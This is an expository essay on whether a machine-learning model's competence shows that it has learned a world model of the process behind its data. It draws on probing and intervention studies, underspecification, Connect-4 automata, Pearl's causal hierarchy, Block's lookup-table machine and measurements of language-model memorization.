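# Whether a model's competence shows that it has learned the process behind its data

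## Competence, world models and the process behind the data

A machine-learning system learns a task from examples, and its makers judge it by how well it does on new examples of much the same kind. Good results show that the system is competent, but not how it gets them. A language model that predicts the next word of a text has learned from sentences that people wrote about physical objects, places and one another. It may predict well because something inside it tracks those objects and places, or because it has picked up regularities in the sentences themselves. *Beyond World Models* (2025) states the general alternatives as neural networks either capturing the causal processes that generated their data or manipulating surface patterns without any internal structure that mirrors the real mechanism. (The paper argues that even a network of the first sort need not understand anything.) Competence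 alone does not decide between these alternatives, because a system can do well on data like its training data without containing a model of the process that produced them.

Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4 whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. It correctly chose the ball on the box in all ten runs. They then asked the same question about a sphere and a cube. The physics is the same, because a ball is a sphere and a box is close enough to a cube, but GPT-4 chose the cube on the sphere in eight of ten runs.

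They guess that the model treats the question as a comparison between two phrases and favours the one that better fits how words usually occur together. That works for common phrases but gets worse as the phrases get rarer. This can only be a guess, because the evidence is ten runs of each of two prompts on one model in 2023. The result illustrates the question but gives no information about current models. The mistake also does not prove that GPT-4 lacked a model of balancing, since a system might have one and fail to apply it to unusual wording. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) makes the general point that behaviour alone does not determine which mechanism produced it.

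### Instrumental and worldly knowledge

Yildirim, a psychologist, and Paul, a philosopher, use the example to separate two kinds of knowledge. A system has *instrumental* knowledge of a truth when it can produce that truth in response to a prompt, as part of a broad capacity to do tasks. To have *worldly* knowledge, it must also grasp a truth about things and processes in the real world by using a world model, which Yildirim and Paul define as a causal abstraction that preserves the structure of what it represents. One of their examples is a physics engine, the part of a computer game that works out how objects move. The parts of the simulation are related to one another in the same way as the parts of the scene, and the simulated ball rolls when the real one would. Someone who answers the balancing question by mentally running such a simulation will give the same answer for a ball and for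 a sphere, because the simulation doesn't depend on which noun the question uses.

Instrumental knowledge, on their account, still goes well beyond grammar. To predict text accurately, a language model has to infer what task the text involves. For example, "TL;DR" signals that a summary follows, and paired sentences in two languages suggest a translation. Translation is also their best example of an ability with little worldly knowledge behind it. Most progress in machine translation came from better statistics, not from formal analysis of meaning. A model may therefore translate well by learning how words and phrases in one language correspond to those in another, without connecting either language to a shared representation of the physical world.

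Yildirim and Paul think worldly knowledge comes in degrees. Detailed world models take a lot of computation, and a full physics engine may need as much as a large language model. Most tasks do not justify that much computation. A coarse simulation is enough to predict whether a spilled liquid will run left or right, though predicting its exact path takes a fine one. They cite work by Ho and colleagues on maze planning, in which the planner's simplified representation leaves out many of the walls and still yields a good route. They therefore expect a trade-off in which a language model acquires worldly knowledge to the degree that tasks common in its training require it, and its predictions get worse where a finer simulation would be necessary. They offer this as a proposal and do not measure where the balance lies.

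In *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson object to the word "instrumental". They point out that in psychology, instrumental knowledge is what a person or animal learns about the effects of its own actions, and it supports intervening in the world, which guessing what comes next does not. They imagine someone who sees coloured lights on a wall: green, yellow, red, green, yellow, red. This person can predict the next colour without any idea that a traffic light outside makes the sequence, or of what would change it. They conclude that no amount of prediction can yield a grasp of causes, but the example shows only that prediction is possible without knowledge of the source, not that no predictor ever acquires such knowledge. The term *instrumental competence* avoids the dispute over the word because it means the ability to perform well on tasks, whatever internal mechanism produces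 the performance.

### Basic terms

The traffic light can also illustrate the remaining terms. Suppose green lasts twenty seconds, yellow and red last ten seconds each, and someone writes down the colour on the wall every ten seconds. The record repeats the sequence green, green, yellow, red.

The *data-generating process* is the states, rules and causes, in the world or in a simulator, that produced the data. For the traffic light, it is the controller, with its clock and its fixed order of lamps. A *latent state* is the hidden situation behind an observation. An entry "green" could come from the first or the second half of the controller's green phase, and the next entry depends on which half it is. The controller is also a *finite automaton*, a system with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them as symbols arrive. It has four states, and its only symbol is the tick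 of the clock, which moves it to the next state. A *world model* is a stand-in for the data-generating process that keeps its structure, meaning its states and how they change. For the traffic light, four states in a ring would be enough.

The *training distribution* is the range and frequency of inputs in a system's training data. If all the training records come from ordinary weekdays, a record from another ordinary weekday is on-distribution. A record from a night when the controller switches to flashing yellow is out of distribution, and a predictor with a perfect weekday score may make useless predictions for it.

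A researcher could train a small neural network to predict the next colour. As the network processes a record, its internal units take on numerical values called activations. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read some quantity from those activations, such as whether the light is in its first or second green. An *intervention* is a deliberate change to a variable or an activation, made to see what depends on it. For example, the researcher could replace the activations for the first green with those for the second and check whether the network's prediction changes from green to yellow.

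### When a network contains a world model

Debates about world models often go wrong because people mean different things by the phrase. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives a definition that experimenters can test. Roughly, a network has and uses a world model if its computation *factors through* a simplified representation of the process behind its data. This means the computation can be split into a step that produces the representation and a later step that uses it.

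Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner controlled by a neural network. The world, W, is the real living room with the robot in it. A camera turns the room into an image, a step they call α. The network can be split at some middle layer into two parts. The first part, f₁, turns the image into activations, and the second, f₂, turns the activations into motor signals. The candidate world model, M, is a floor plan with the robot's position marked on it.

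There are then two ways to get from the room to the floor plan. A person can look at the room and mark the robot's position, which is the function φ₁. Or the camera can take its image, the first part of the network can process it, and a readout g can turn the resulting activations into a mark on the plan. The network contains the world model if both ways lead to the same mark, whatever the state w of the room:

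φ₁(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

This only means that the network contains the floor plan. For the robot to use it, the marked position must also determine how the robot moves, so there must be a rule φ₂ from positions to movements that matches the output of the second part of the network. For example, if the mark is just short of the sofa, that position determines the turn, and the colour of the curtains, which the camera also records, doesn't affect it.

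The definition needs further limits, because otherwise one could apply any function to the activations and call the result a model. Li and colleagues therefore allow only simple functions. The readout g is typically linear, as in most probes, and φ₁ should be something a person can describe and understand. They also rule out cases in which the model follows trivially from the data or the task.

A world model counts as *learned* only if no function as simple as the probe could compute it directly from the input. If the vacuum cleaner received its coordinates from a radio beacon, finding coordinates among its activations would reveal nothing about the network. The traffic-light network also fails this test. A simple linear rule can distinguish the first green from the second given the last two colours in the record, so a probe may succeed by reading little more than a copy of the input. Li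 and colleagues describe a less obvious case, in which counts of which words occur near which others already contain a rough linear model of some facts about geography and social relations. A linear map of places inside a language model may therefore owe more to the text than to anything the network computed.

A world model is *emergent*, in their sense, if no simple function could get it from the output either. A network trained to rate the mood of a text has to represent mood to produce its output, so that representation is not emergent. A world model is *causal* if the output, or some aspect of it, depends on the model. Their example is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked the reviewer's sentiment. The network generated negative text when the researchers fixed that unit at zero and positive text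 when they fixed it at one. The unit demonstrably affects the output but does not determine the next character, so it is a partial model of the world behind the reviews.

Li and colleagues deliberately left accuracy out of these conditions. A program could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. In other respects the definition is lenient. It covers states but not the effects of actions, so a network could do less than a physics engine and still satisfy it, by tracking where the robot is without being able to work out where a left turn would take it. The equations also need to hold only approximately, and a network may combine a partial world model with heuristics (rules that give the right answer on a limited class of inputs), as later studies of networks trained on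 the board game Othello suggest. Li and colleagues suspect that the most one can hope to find in general-purpose systems is a *local* world model, which works for some range of situations and not for others.

### Recoverable, encoded, used

The claim that a system "has a world model" can mean any of three things. The world model may be *recoverable*, meaning that an outsider could reconstruct it from the system's inputs and outputs. It may be *encoded* in the system's internal activations. Or it may be *used*, meaning that the system's outputs depend on it. Even a household device can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others.

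In an old thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes the heating circuit. The strip encodes the current temperature, but nothing in the device represents how fast the walls lose heat or what the radiator does to the air. Yet Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove that an observer can interpret any system that succeeds at such a regulation task as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as signals come in. The observer supplies this model, and it may be trivial. For the thermostat, it need only include "too cold" and "warm enough".

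Suppose a route planner stores no map, only a long table that gives the next junction to drive to for every pair of current junction and destination. Each entry reveals a street, because the planner can only send drivers along streets that exist. An outsider who queries every entry can draw the road network, apart from streets that lie on no recommended route. But the planner looks up one entry at a time, and its working state never contains the layout of the city. *General agents contain world models* (2025) makes a similar claim about what can be recovered from agents that pursue goals. It gives an algorithm that takes an agent's policy, the rule that maps what the agent has observed and its goal to its next action, and returns an approximation of how the environment changes. The paper describes this information as "encoded" in the policy, but the algorithm shows only that an outsider can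 recover it.

Suppose the planner still chooses turns from the table but also has a complete street map for its screen. A probe would find the map, but scrambling it would change only the display, so the map is encoded but the directions do not use it. A planner that searches its map for each route does use it, and deleting a bridge from the map changes the directions. If that planner only ever gives directions to the railway station, though, an outsider can recover only the part of the map showing the streets that lead there. The planner may also get its own position on the map wrong and so give bad directions even though the map is accurate. Beckmann and colleagues emphasize this last distinction, between having a faithful map and navigating reliably.

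*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) shows that a network can encode a quantity without using it, with an example small enough to check by hand. The network adds three digits, i, j and k. Three internal units compute i + j, i + j + k, and k, and the output copies only the middle unit. For the digits 1, 2 and 3, the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe on the first unit reads i + j without error, but changing that unit's value from 3 to 9 leaves the output at 6.

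A second network might actually add the first two digits and then add the third. When it processes 4, 5 and 6, the unit for the partial sum holds 9. If that 9 replaces the unit's value while the network processes 1, 2 and 3, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. Geiger and colleagues call this replacement an interchange intervention. If the output matches the prediction for every pair of inputs, the network uses the partial sum held in that unit. The intervention distinguishes this network from the first, although the probe gives both the same perfect score.

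Nobody knows the wiring of a large trained network beforehand, and a probe can mislead in further ways. It may detect something that only correlates with its target, as word frequency does with part of speech, to use an example from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). The network may also encode a property it doesn't need for its task, as *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) warns. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) addresses this by removing the information from the activations and measuring how much the predictions change. In its experiments, a high probe score did not guarantee that the predictions relied on the property.

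More recent language models show the same gap. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave several openly available models a long random walk over a hidden grid, with an arbitrary word standing for each cell. As the walk went on, the models' activations for the words came to mirror the layout of the grid. The prompt then gave a few examples of a rule such as "two cells down", which the models had to apply to a new word. Their accuracy was about 40 per cent on the 4-by-4 grid, which was among their better results. For a one-step rule, choosing at random among neighbouring words would give about 30 per cent. When the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, some models passed 75 per cent on that grid, so difficulty with the rule cannot explain the whole shortfall. Lepori and colleagues call a representation *inert* in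 a context where it can be decoded but plays no causal role in the response. Part of the shortfall may instead come from a weaker representation, since the activations reflected the grid less faithfully once the same words appeared in the examples of the rule.

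## Why success on the training distribution does not settle how a model works

A test score measures how often a system's outputs are right on the test inputs. It does not show what the system would do with other inputs, because many functions agree on any limited set of inputs and differ elsewhere. It also does not show how the system computes its outputs, because there are many ways to compute the same function.

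### Functions that agree in training and differ elsewhere

Even a researcher who knows the exact form of the process that generated the data may be unable to estimate its parameters. In a standard model of an epidemic, infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and stay infectious for D days on average. At the start almost everyone can still catch it, so infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and the researcher can estimate only that difference from early data. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 per day and D is ten days, but also if β is 1.2 per day and D is one day. The two curves are almost the same at first, but an early case infects three other people on average in the first epidemic and only 1.2 in the second. The first epidemic peaks with about 30 per cent of the population infected at once, and the second with about 1.5 per cent.

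D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) ran simulations of this kind in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Pairs of values that fitted the early data equally well predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. The fitting procedure returned different pairs depending on its starting value of D. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* when it could return many predictors that do about equally well on new data from the training distribution.

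They looked for the same thing in image recognition by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, then a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed used for training. Their accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, it averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated ones. Copies of a larger classifier, first trained on a much bigger collection, averaged 55.5 per cent on the pixelated photographs, but their accuracy still varied several times more there than on the ordinary ones.

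The low average could mean that the training data favour features that stop working when the picture changes, in which case all 50 copies should share the fault. The wide spread, however, means that the training data did not determine which function the training procedure would return. Neither number shows whether any of the copies contained a model of the objects in the photographs.

### One function, many computations

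Two systems can also give the same output for every possible input and still work differently. The function XOR takes two digits, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One way to compute it is to check that at least one digit is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first digit is 1, then whether only the second is, and return 1 if either holds. The two procedures give the same answer for all four inputs, but their intermediate values differ.

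Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) state the general case in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* Latent variables z produce an observation x, and a task is a function h from observations to answers. A *realization* of the task is any function, or chain of functions, that gives the same answer as h on every observation the process can produce. A *flat* realization maps the observation directly to the answer. A *hierarchical* realization, g ∘ Φ, first computes a representation Φ(x), then applies g to it. The representation learns the world model if Φ(x) equals z up to some simple transformation, such as a linear one.

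Suppose the observation is a photograph of two dice and the task is to report whether their total is even. One hierarchical realization reads the two numbers and adds them. Another turns each pair of numbers into an arbitrary code and uses a g that maps that code to the answer. A flat realization maps pixels directly to "even" or "odd". All three have zero error by definition, so the error gives no reason to expect one over another.

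*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that compute the same function. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. Each picture comes from a small network that turns a pixel's position into a colour, and this one draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues gave the second network an equivalent layout and random weights, then trained it by gradient descent, the usual method, to reproduce the skull pixel by pixel. It succeeded, and because pixel positions are the only inputs, the two networks agree on practically every input.

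The two networks have little in common internally. In the bred network, the left-right symmetry of the skull appears in the early layers, and some individual weights each control one feature, such as how far the mouth opens. In the trained network, the symmetry appears only in the output layer, and changing any single weight distorts the picture in a way that makes no visual sense. The bred network generated the trained network's data, so the trained network reproduced its data almost perfectly without reproducing the organization of the process behind them. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models are similarly disorganized, but their direct evidence comes from very small networks that each draw one picture.

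Looking inside a network may not settle the question either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. They found that many parts of the network connecting its inputs to its output computed XOR perfectly on their own. Two different algorithms also scored perfectly when tested with the interchange interventions of Geiger and colleagues, and each fitted the network in several places. The test can therefore rule out algorithms that fail it, but more than one may pass. XOR may be an unusually permissive example, since its four possible inputs allow few replacements that could expose a wrong algorithm.

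### A guesser that ignores the board

A system can also predict almost perfectly without keeping track of anything. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a game they call cumulative Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping disks into a seven-column grid, and each disk falls to the lowest free place in its column. Unlike in ordinary Connect-4, play continues until the grid is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The record of a game is a list of column numbers from 1 to 7. A move is legal as long as its column has room, so the state of the game is just the number of disks in each column.

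If each of seven columns is 1,000 places high, each has 1,001 possible counts, which gives about 10²¹ states. Consider a model that picks a column uniformly at random, regardless of earlier moves. Every move it could pick is legal unless some column is full, and no column is full in (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3 per cent, of the states.

This guesser does very well on the usual test, which checks whether the predicted next move is legal, although it has no information about the board. It would do much worse if it had to play a whole game by itself, because it would have to name each column exactly 1,000 times in 7,000 guesses. The chance of that is about one in a hundred billion.

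The test misses the problem because it looks only one move ahead. Every column is open both on an empty board and on a board with a single disk in column 1, and nearly every continuation that is legal on one is legal on the other. The shortest continuation that separates them is a thousand moves in column 1, because the last disk fits only on the board that started empty. More generally, if no column on either of two boards holds more than 500 disks, the same sequences are legal on both for the next 500 moves.

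Vafa and colleagues connect this to the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about finite automata. Two histories are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are legal after each. The smallest automaton that accepts the legal sequences has one state for each class of equivalent histories. For any two of its states, some continuation is therefore legal from one and not the other, but the theorem sets no general limit on how long the shortest such continuation can be. In their terms, the *interior* of a pair of states is the set of continuations that are legal from both. The *boundary* is the set of continuations that are legal from the first state but not the second, and that stay legal from both until the last move. When the interior is large, a model can easily confuse the two states without any effect on its next-move accuracy.

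This suggests two better tests. The first uses two histories that lead to different states. A model should accept the boundary continuations after one history and reject them after the other. Vafa and colleagues measure the share of the boundary that a model gets right in this way. The guesser scores zero for every such pair because it accepts everything after any history. The second test uses two histories that lead to the same state, after which a model should accept the same continuations. The guesser passes this test perfectly because it treats all histories alike, so passing it means little without the first test.

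### Exact prediction and nearly exact prediction

There is a condition under which next-move accuracy does settle the matter. In the definition of Vafa and colleagues, a model *recovers* an automaton if, after every history that leads to any valid state, the sequences it can go on to generate are exactly the sequences the automaton accepts from that state. Their Proposition 2.3 states that this holds if and only if the model is exact one symbol at a time:

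m(a | s) > 0 if and only if a is legal after s, for every legal history s and every symbol a

Here m(a | s) is the probability that the model gives to symbol a after history s. The proof is short. If the model generates the right sequences, it also generates the right sequences of length one, which are the legal next symbols. In the other direction, a sequence is legal exactly when each of its steps is legal, since an illegal step leads to a state from which there is no way back. A model that is right about every step is therefore right about every sequence. (Trained language models give every symbol at least a tiny probability, so in practice Vafa and colleagues count a symbol as possible only above a small threshold.)

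The proposition depends on the words "every legal history". In the tall version of Connect-4, the legal next moves change only when a column is full, which happens in fewer than one per cent of states. Next moves give information about the counts only in those states, which are exactly where the guesser fails. An average over all states gives them almost no weight, so a model with 99.3 per cent accuracy could have learned nearly the whole game or nothing about it.

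*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result about networks' internal representations. It studies a class of models that includes language models such as GPT-2. Each model turns the input x into a vector f(x) and has a vector g(y) for each possible output y. It gives y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), so outputs whose vectors point the same way as f(x) are more likely. If two models give exactly the same probabilities, and the vectors of one of them span the whole space, then an invertible linear transformation maps one model's input vectors to the other's.

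This no longer follows if the probabilities are only nearly the same. Nielsen and colleagues start from a model in which all output vectors have the same length and each input vector points most nearly towards the vector of the output the model predicts. They build a second model by rearranging the output vectors and moving the input vectors with them. The second model predicts the same output for each input, but that output's vector has different neighbours, so the models differ only in how they divide the remaining probability among the less likely outputs. As the output vectors are made longer, that remaining probability shrinks towards zero, and so does the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the models, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Lengthening the output vectors does not change the input vectors, and for some rearrangements no linear transformation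 turns one model's input vectors into the other's.

The effect also occurs in models that were not specially built. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled pictures, and found that some performed similarly well but had substantially different representations. They also define a stricter distance between distributions, which does guarantee similar representations when it is small. In their experiments on synthetic data, wider networks were closer by this measure. Whether near-agreement between models guarantees similar representations therefore depends on how it is measured, and a low training loss alone is not enough.

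Even exact recovery of the automaton is a fact only about a system's behaviour. One program could play cumulative Connect-4 legally by keeping a running total for each of the seven columns and updating one total after each move. A second could keep no totals and search the whole list of past moves each time it checks whether a column is full. A lookup table with an entry for every possible history would also work. All three recover the automaton in the sense of the proposition, because the definition depends only on sequences. An outsider can recover the automaton from a system's exact predictions, but this leaves open whether the system encodes or uses it.

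The outsider may also recover less than the process that produced the data. A real board has a pattern of disks in two colours, and one player may already have four in a row. Neither fact affects which moves are legal in this version of the game, so the smallest automaton records only the number of disks in each of the seven columns. No test based on legal moves could show whether a model also tracks the colours.

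### Latent variables that the data do not determine

The colours of the disks do not affect which moves are legal, but latent variables can be impossible to identify even when they affect every observation. Suppose that temperature and humidity together determine the readings on an instrument panel. They vary independently, and each follows a bell curve, with units chosen so that both curves have the same width. A plot of many pairs of values forms a round cloud that is densest in the middle. The cloud looks the same after a 45-degree rotation, but each new coordinate is a mixture of temperature and humidity.

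A second process could instead draw the two mixtures at random, reverse the mixing, and produce the readings from the result. Its readings would have exactly the same distribution as the first process's, so a learner that sees only the panel cannot find out which pair of variables is the real one, no matter how many readings it sees.

Zhang and colleagues use a lemma from earlier work to show that this problem is not limited to bell curves. For any distribution of continuous latent variables, an invertible transformation turns them into independent variables with standard bell curves. One can apply that transformation, rotate the result and then undo the transformation. The new variables have the same distribution as the true ones and account for the observations equally well. In the panel example, the mixing was a simple rotation, which a linear readout could reverse. In general, the transformation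 bends the space before and after the rotation, so the true variables may be mixed in a complicated way. Zhang and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, a learner cannot recover the latent variables from observations alone, even up to a simple transformation.

The theorem about exactly equal probabilities does not remove this difficulty, because it compares one network with another and not with the world. Two networks could have the same representation up to a linear transformation and both have the wrong variables. Zhang and colleagues are nevertheless more optimistic about trained networks, because realizations that fit the data equally well can differ in complexity, and training may favour the simpler ones.

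### Different causes behind identical data

Suppose a machine has two warning lights, X and Y. Each is on half the time, and a long log shows that they match in 90 per cent of entries. X could be switching on and off at random while Y copies it with 90 per cent reliability. The log would look the same if Y switched at random and X copied it with that reliability, or if a hidden switch controlled X directly and Y with 90 per cent reliability.

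| How the machine works | Chance that Y is on when an observer sees X on | Chance that Y is on after an engineer switches X on |
|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Y causes X | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| A hidden switch controls both | 0.9 | 0.5 |

When the engineer forces X on in the second machine, Y still varies randomly, because X does not affect Y in that machine. The three machines produce the same log, so the best possible predictor of the next entry is the same for all of them. A longer log would not help tell them apart, because they differ only in what happens when someone intervenes.

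In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) divide questions about a process into a three-layer hierarchy named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest layer concerns what observing one variable indicates about another. The middle layer concerns what would happen after an intervention. The top layer concerns what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. They prove that for almost all causal models, information from one layer does not determine the answers at the layers above it. "Almost all" means that if someone drew a model at random from a smooth distribution over the possible models, the chance of drawing an exception would be zero.

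The difference between the middle layer and the top one is harder to see, because even an experiment may not reveal it. One drug might do nothing for a disease from which half of patients recover anyway. Another might save the half who would otherwise die and kill the half who would otherwise recover. A randomized trial of either drug would find 50 per cent recovery with and without treatment. But a patient who died after taking the first drug would have died anyway, while one who died after taking the second would have lived without it.

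Causal knowledge is still attainable despite the theorem. Bareinboim and colleagues devote much of their work to methods that combine data with partial knowledge of the process, such as which variables can influence which, to reach conclusions about interventions that nobody has carried out. The content of the training data also matters. If the log also included entries marked as coming from days when the engineer switched X on by hand, Y would be on in 90 per cent of those entries for the first machine and 50 per cent for the other two. A predictor could do well on them only if it gave the right figure for its own machine. The second and third machines would still produce identical data until someone switched Y by hand.

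## Stored examples and surface cues

The simplest way to give right answers without a model of the process behind them is to store the answers. A lookup table pairs each input with an output. When given an input, the program searches the table for an exact match and returns the corresponding output. If there is no match, it has nothing to return.

### A conversation from a list

*Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, describes a machine that could hold an hour's conversation by looking up its replies. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Block imagines a large team of programmers who write out every conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible, perhaps by asking themselves what a particular person would say. When the interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations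 that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator answers with C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C, and types its fourth sentence. It can continue this way until the hour is over.

The machine has a sensible reply to everything the interrogator could type in that time, so no questions can expose it. Block thinks it still has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. The example applies equally to world models. The machine may correctly answer whether a ball will balance on a box, but it only matches strings of letters and does not represent the ball or the box.

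Such a table needs an entry for every sequence of moves. In the tall version of Connect-4, each of the first 20 moves can go in any of seven columns, which gives 7²⁰, or about 8 × 10¹⁶, sequences. But only the heights of the columns matter, and 20 disks can produce 230,230 combinations of heights, so on average the table repeats the same information about 350 billion times.

Conversation would require storing far more. Block considers a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences, with room for 100 of them in an hour. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He also describes a version of the machine that stores a tree, with a single reply to each thing the interrogator might say. The number of paths then depends only on the interrogator's sentences, but if those are half of the total, there are still 10⁷⁵⁰ paths.

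Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. That is enough to refute the view he was attacking, which defines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to anything, and to show that competence does not logically require a world model. But logical possibility is no reason to think that any real system works this way, and there are good physical reasons to doubt it. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a test such a machine could pass, given the limits on storing and transmitting information in space and time. *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (2015) summarizes his result as no more than a few seconds. Block had suggested a smaller machine with a limited vocabulary, fewer stored conversations and some tricks for changing the subject. It might do as well as an ordinary person who gets bored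 and stops listening, but it would no longer be a pure lookup table.

Other critics dispute what Block says about intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that nobody has to think up the table's replies. If a program modelled a human mind, an automatic procedure could run it in advance on every possible input and store the results. The table would then be an optimized version of the program, and McDermott thinks it should get credit for whatever mental states the program has.

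McDermott's argument makes it harder to be sure that the table is unintelligent, but it matters less for world models. If a physics simulator filled a table with its predictions, the table would be like the route planner's, in that an outsider could recover a model from it but the program would not use one. McDermott also mentions a proposal by Dowe and Hajek that a program should count as passing only if it is of reasonable size, so that it has to compress its information about the world. Trained networks are under some pressure to compress, because they are much smaller than their training data.

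### How much language models memorize

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The model takes up about 32 gigabytes and its training text about 7 terabytes, so the model cannot contain a full copy of the text, but it could contain parts of it.

Measuring how much a model has memorized is difficult because it can reproduce a training example without having stored it. If the training text gives the value of 2¹⁰⁰, a model might calculate the same digits. Morris and colleagues therefore distinguish *unintended memorization*, which is information about the specific training examples, from *generalization*, which is information about the process that generated the data.

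They measure memorization by compression. A model that gives a text the probability p makes it possible to encode that text in about −log₂ p bits, so better predictions mean shorter codes. Let θ be a reference model that stands in for the true process, and θ̂ the model under study. The memorization of a text x is the number of bits that θ̂ saves over the reference model:

log₂ max{p(x | θ), p(x | θ̂)} − log₂ p(x | θ)

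If the reference model needs 40 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 10, the trained model has memorized 30 bits of it. If the trained model needs 50, it has memorized none.

Morris and colleagues first trained small models on random sequences of *tokens*, the words or pieces of words that language models process. Random sequences have no pattern to learn, so whatever a model retains about them is memorized. The models were *transformers*, the type of network behind most language models, with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. The amount they memorized rose with the size of the dataset until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. This figure depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits per parameter in even smaller transformers with a different kind of random data. If the higher figure also held for the model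 with 8 billion parameters, that model could store 3.6 gigabytes, about one two-thousandth of the size of its training text. Because text can be compressed, it could store a larger share of the content than that, but still a small one.

Morris and colleagues then trained models on carefully deduplicated web text. Memorization of individual passages increased with model size and decreased with training set size. When the training set was very small, the models could complete every 64-token passage in it from the first 32 tokens. With enough data, they completed passages from the training set hardly more often than passages they had never seen, so Morris and colleagues attribute the remaining successes to generalization. Models may still complete a famous speech or a software licence from memory, because such texts occur many times in ordinary training data. But a large model's competence on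 the average passage cannot come mainly from storage. In these experiments, performance on new text began to improve only once the data exceeded the model's capacity.

"Generalization" here covers anything that improves prediction beyond the particular examples, including mere regularities in which words follow which others.

### Matching to similar cases

A store of examples is much more useful if a new input does not have to match one of them exactly. A *nearest-neighbour* program measures how far the new input is from each stored example and returns the output of the closest one. Suppose it stores the results of 100 throws of a ball at 45 degrees, with speeds from 0.1 to 10 metres per second in steps of 0.1. On level ground and without air resistance, a ball thrown at speed v lands v²/9.8 metres away. For a throw at 7.04 metres per second, the program returns the result stored for 7.0,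 which is 5.00 metres, while the right answer is 5.06. Between the slowest and fastest stored throws, its error is never more than about ten centimetres.

For a throw at 20 metres per second, the closest example is still the one at 10. The program returns 10.2 metres, but the ball would go 40.8. The program has no rule relating speed to distance, and no test at speeds below 10 would reveal this. It also needs examples close to every input it receives. If the result depended on six quantities, such as speed, angle and wind, and each could take 100 values, the same coverage would require 10¹² throws.

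An *n-gram* model does something similar with text, matching only the last few words. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) describes the usual procedure. If n is 3, the model stores how often each word follows each pair of words in its training text. To predict the next word of a new text, it looks up the last two words and gives each candidate a probability equal to its share of the recorded continuations. If the pair never occurred in training, the model *backs off* by dropping the earlier word and looking up the last word alone. If that fails too, it uses the overall frequencies of words.

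For example, the training text might contain "off the" ten times, followed by "table" six times, "shelf" three times and "bus" once. The model then gives "table" a probability of 0.6 after "The cup fell off the". It gives the same probability after "She paid the driver and got off the", because the words that matter are too far back. A larger n would help here, but longer sequences are rarer, so the model would more often have no match and back off.

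Simple counts reproduce many of a language model's predictions, even though the model can use much longer contexts than the counts do. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, trained transformers on Wikipedia and on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories generated by GPT-4. He compared their predictions for new text with those of rules that use up to seven preceding tokens. A rule can require each of these tokens, ignore it, or accept any token in its place. One story contains "Roxy loved to climb", but the model's top prediction after "loved to" was "play". A rule that matches a full stop, any one token and then "loved to" gives the same prediction.

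| Rule compared with the model | Same top prediction, TinyStories | Same top prediction, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed back-off procedure | 57% | 44% |
| Closest rule that uses an unbroken run of the latest tokens | 65% | 53% |
| Closest rule of any kind | 79% | 68% |

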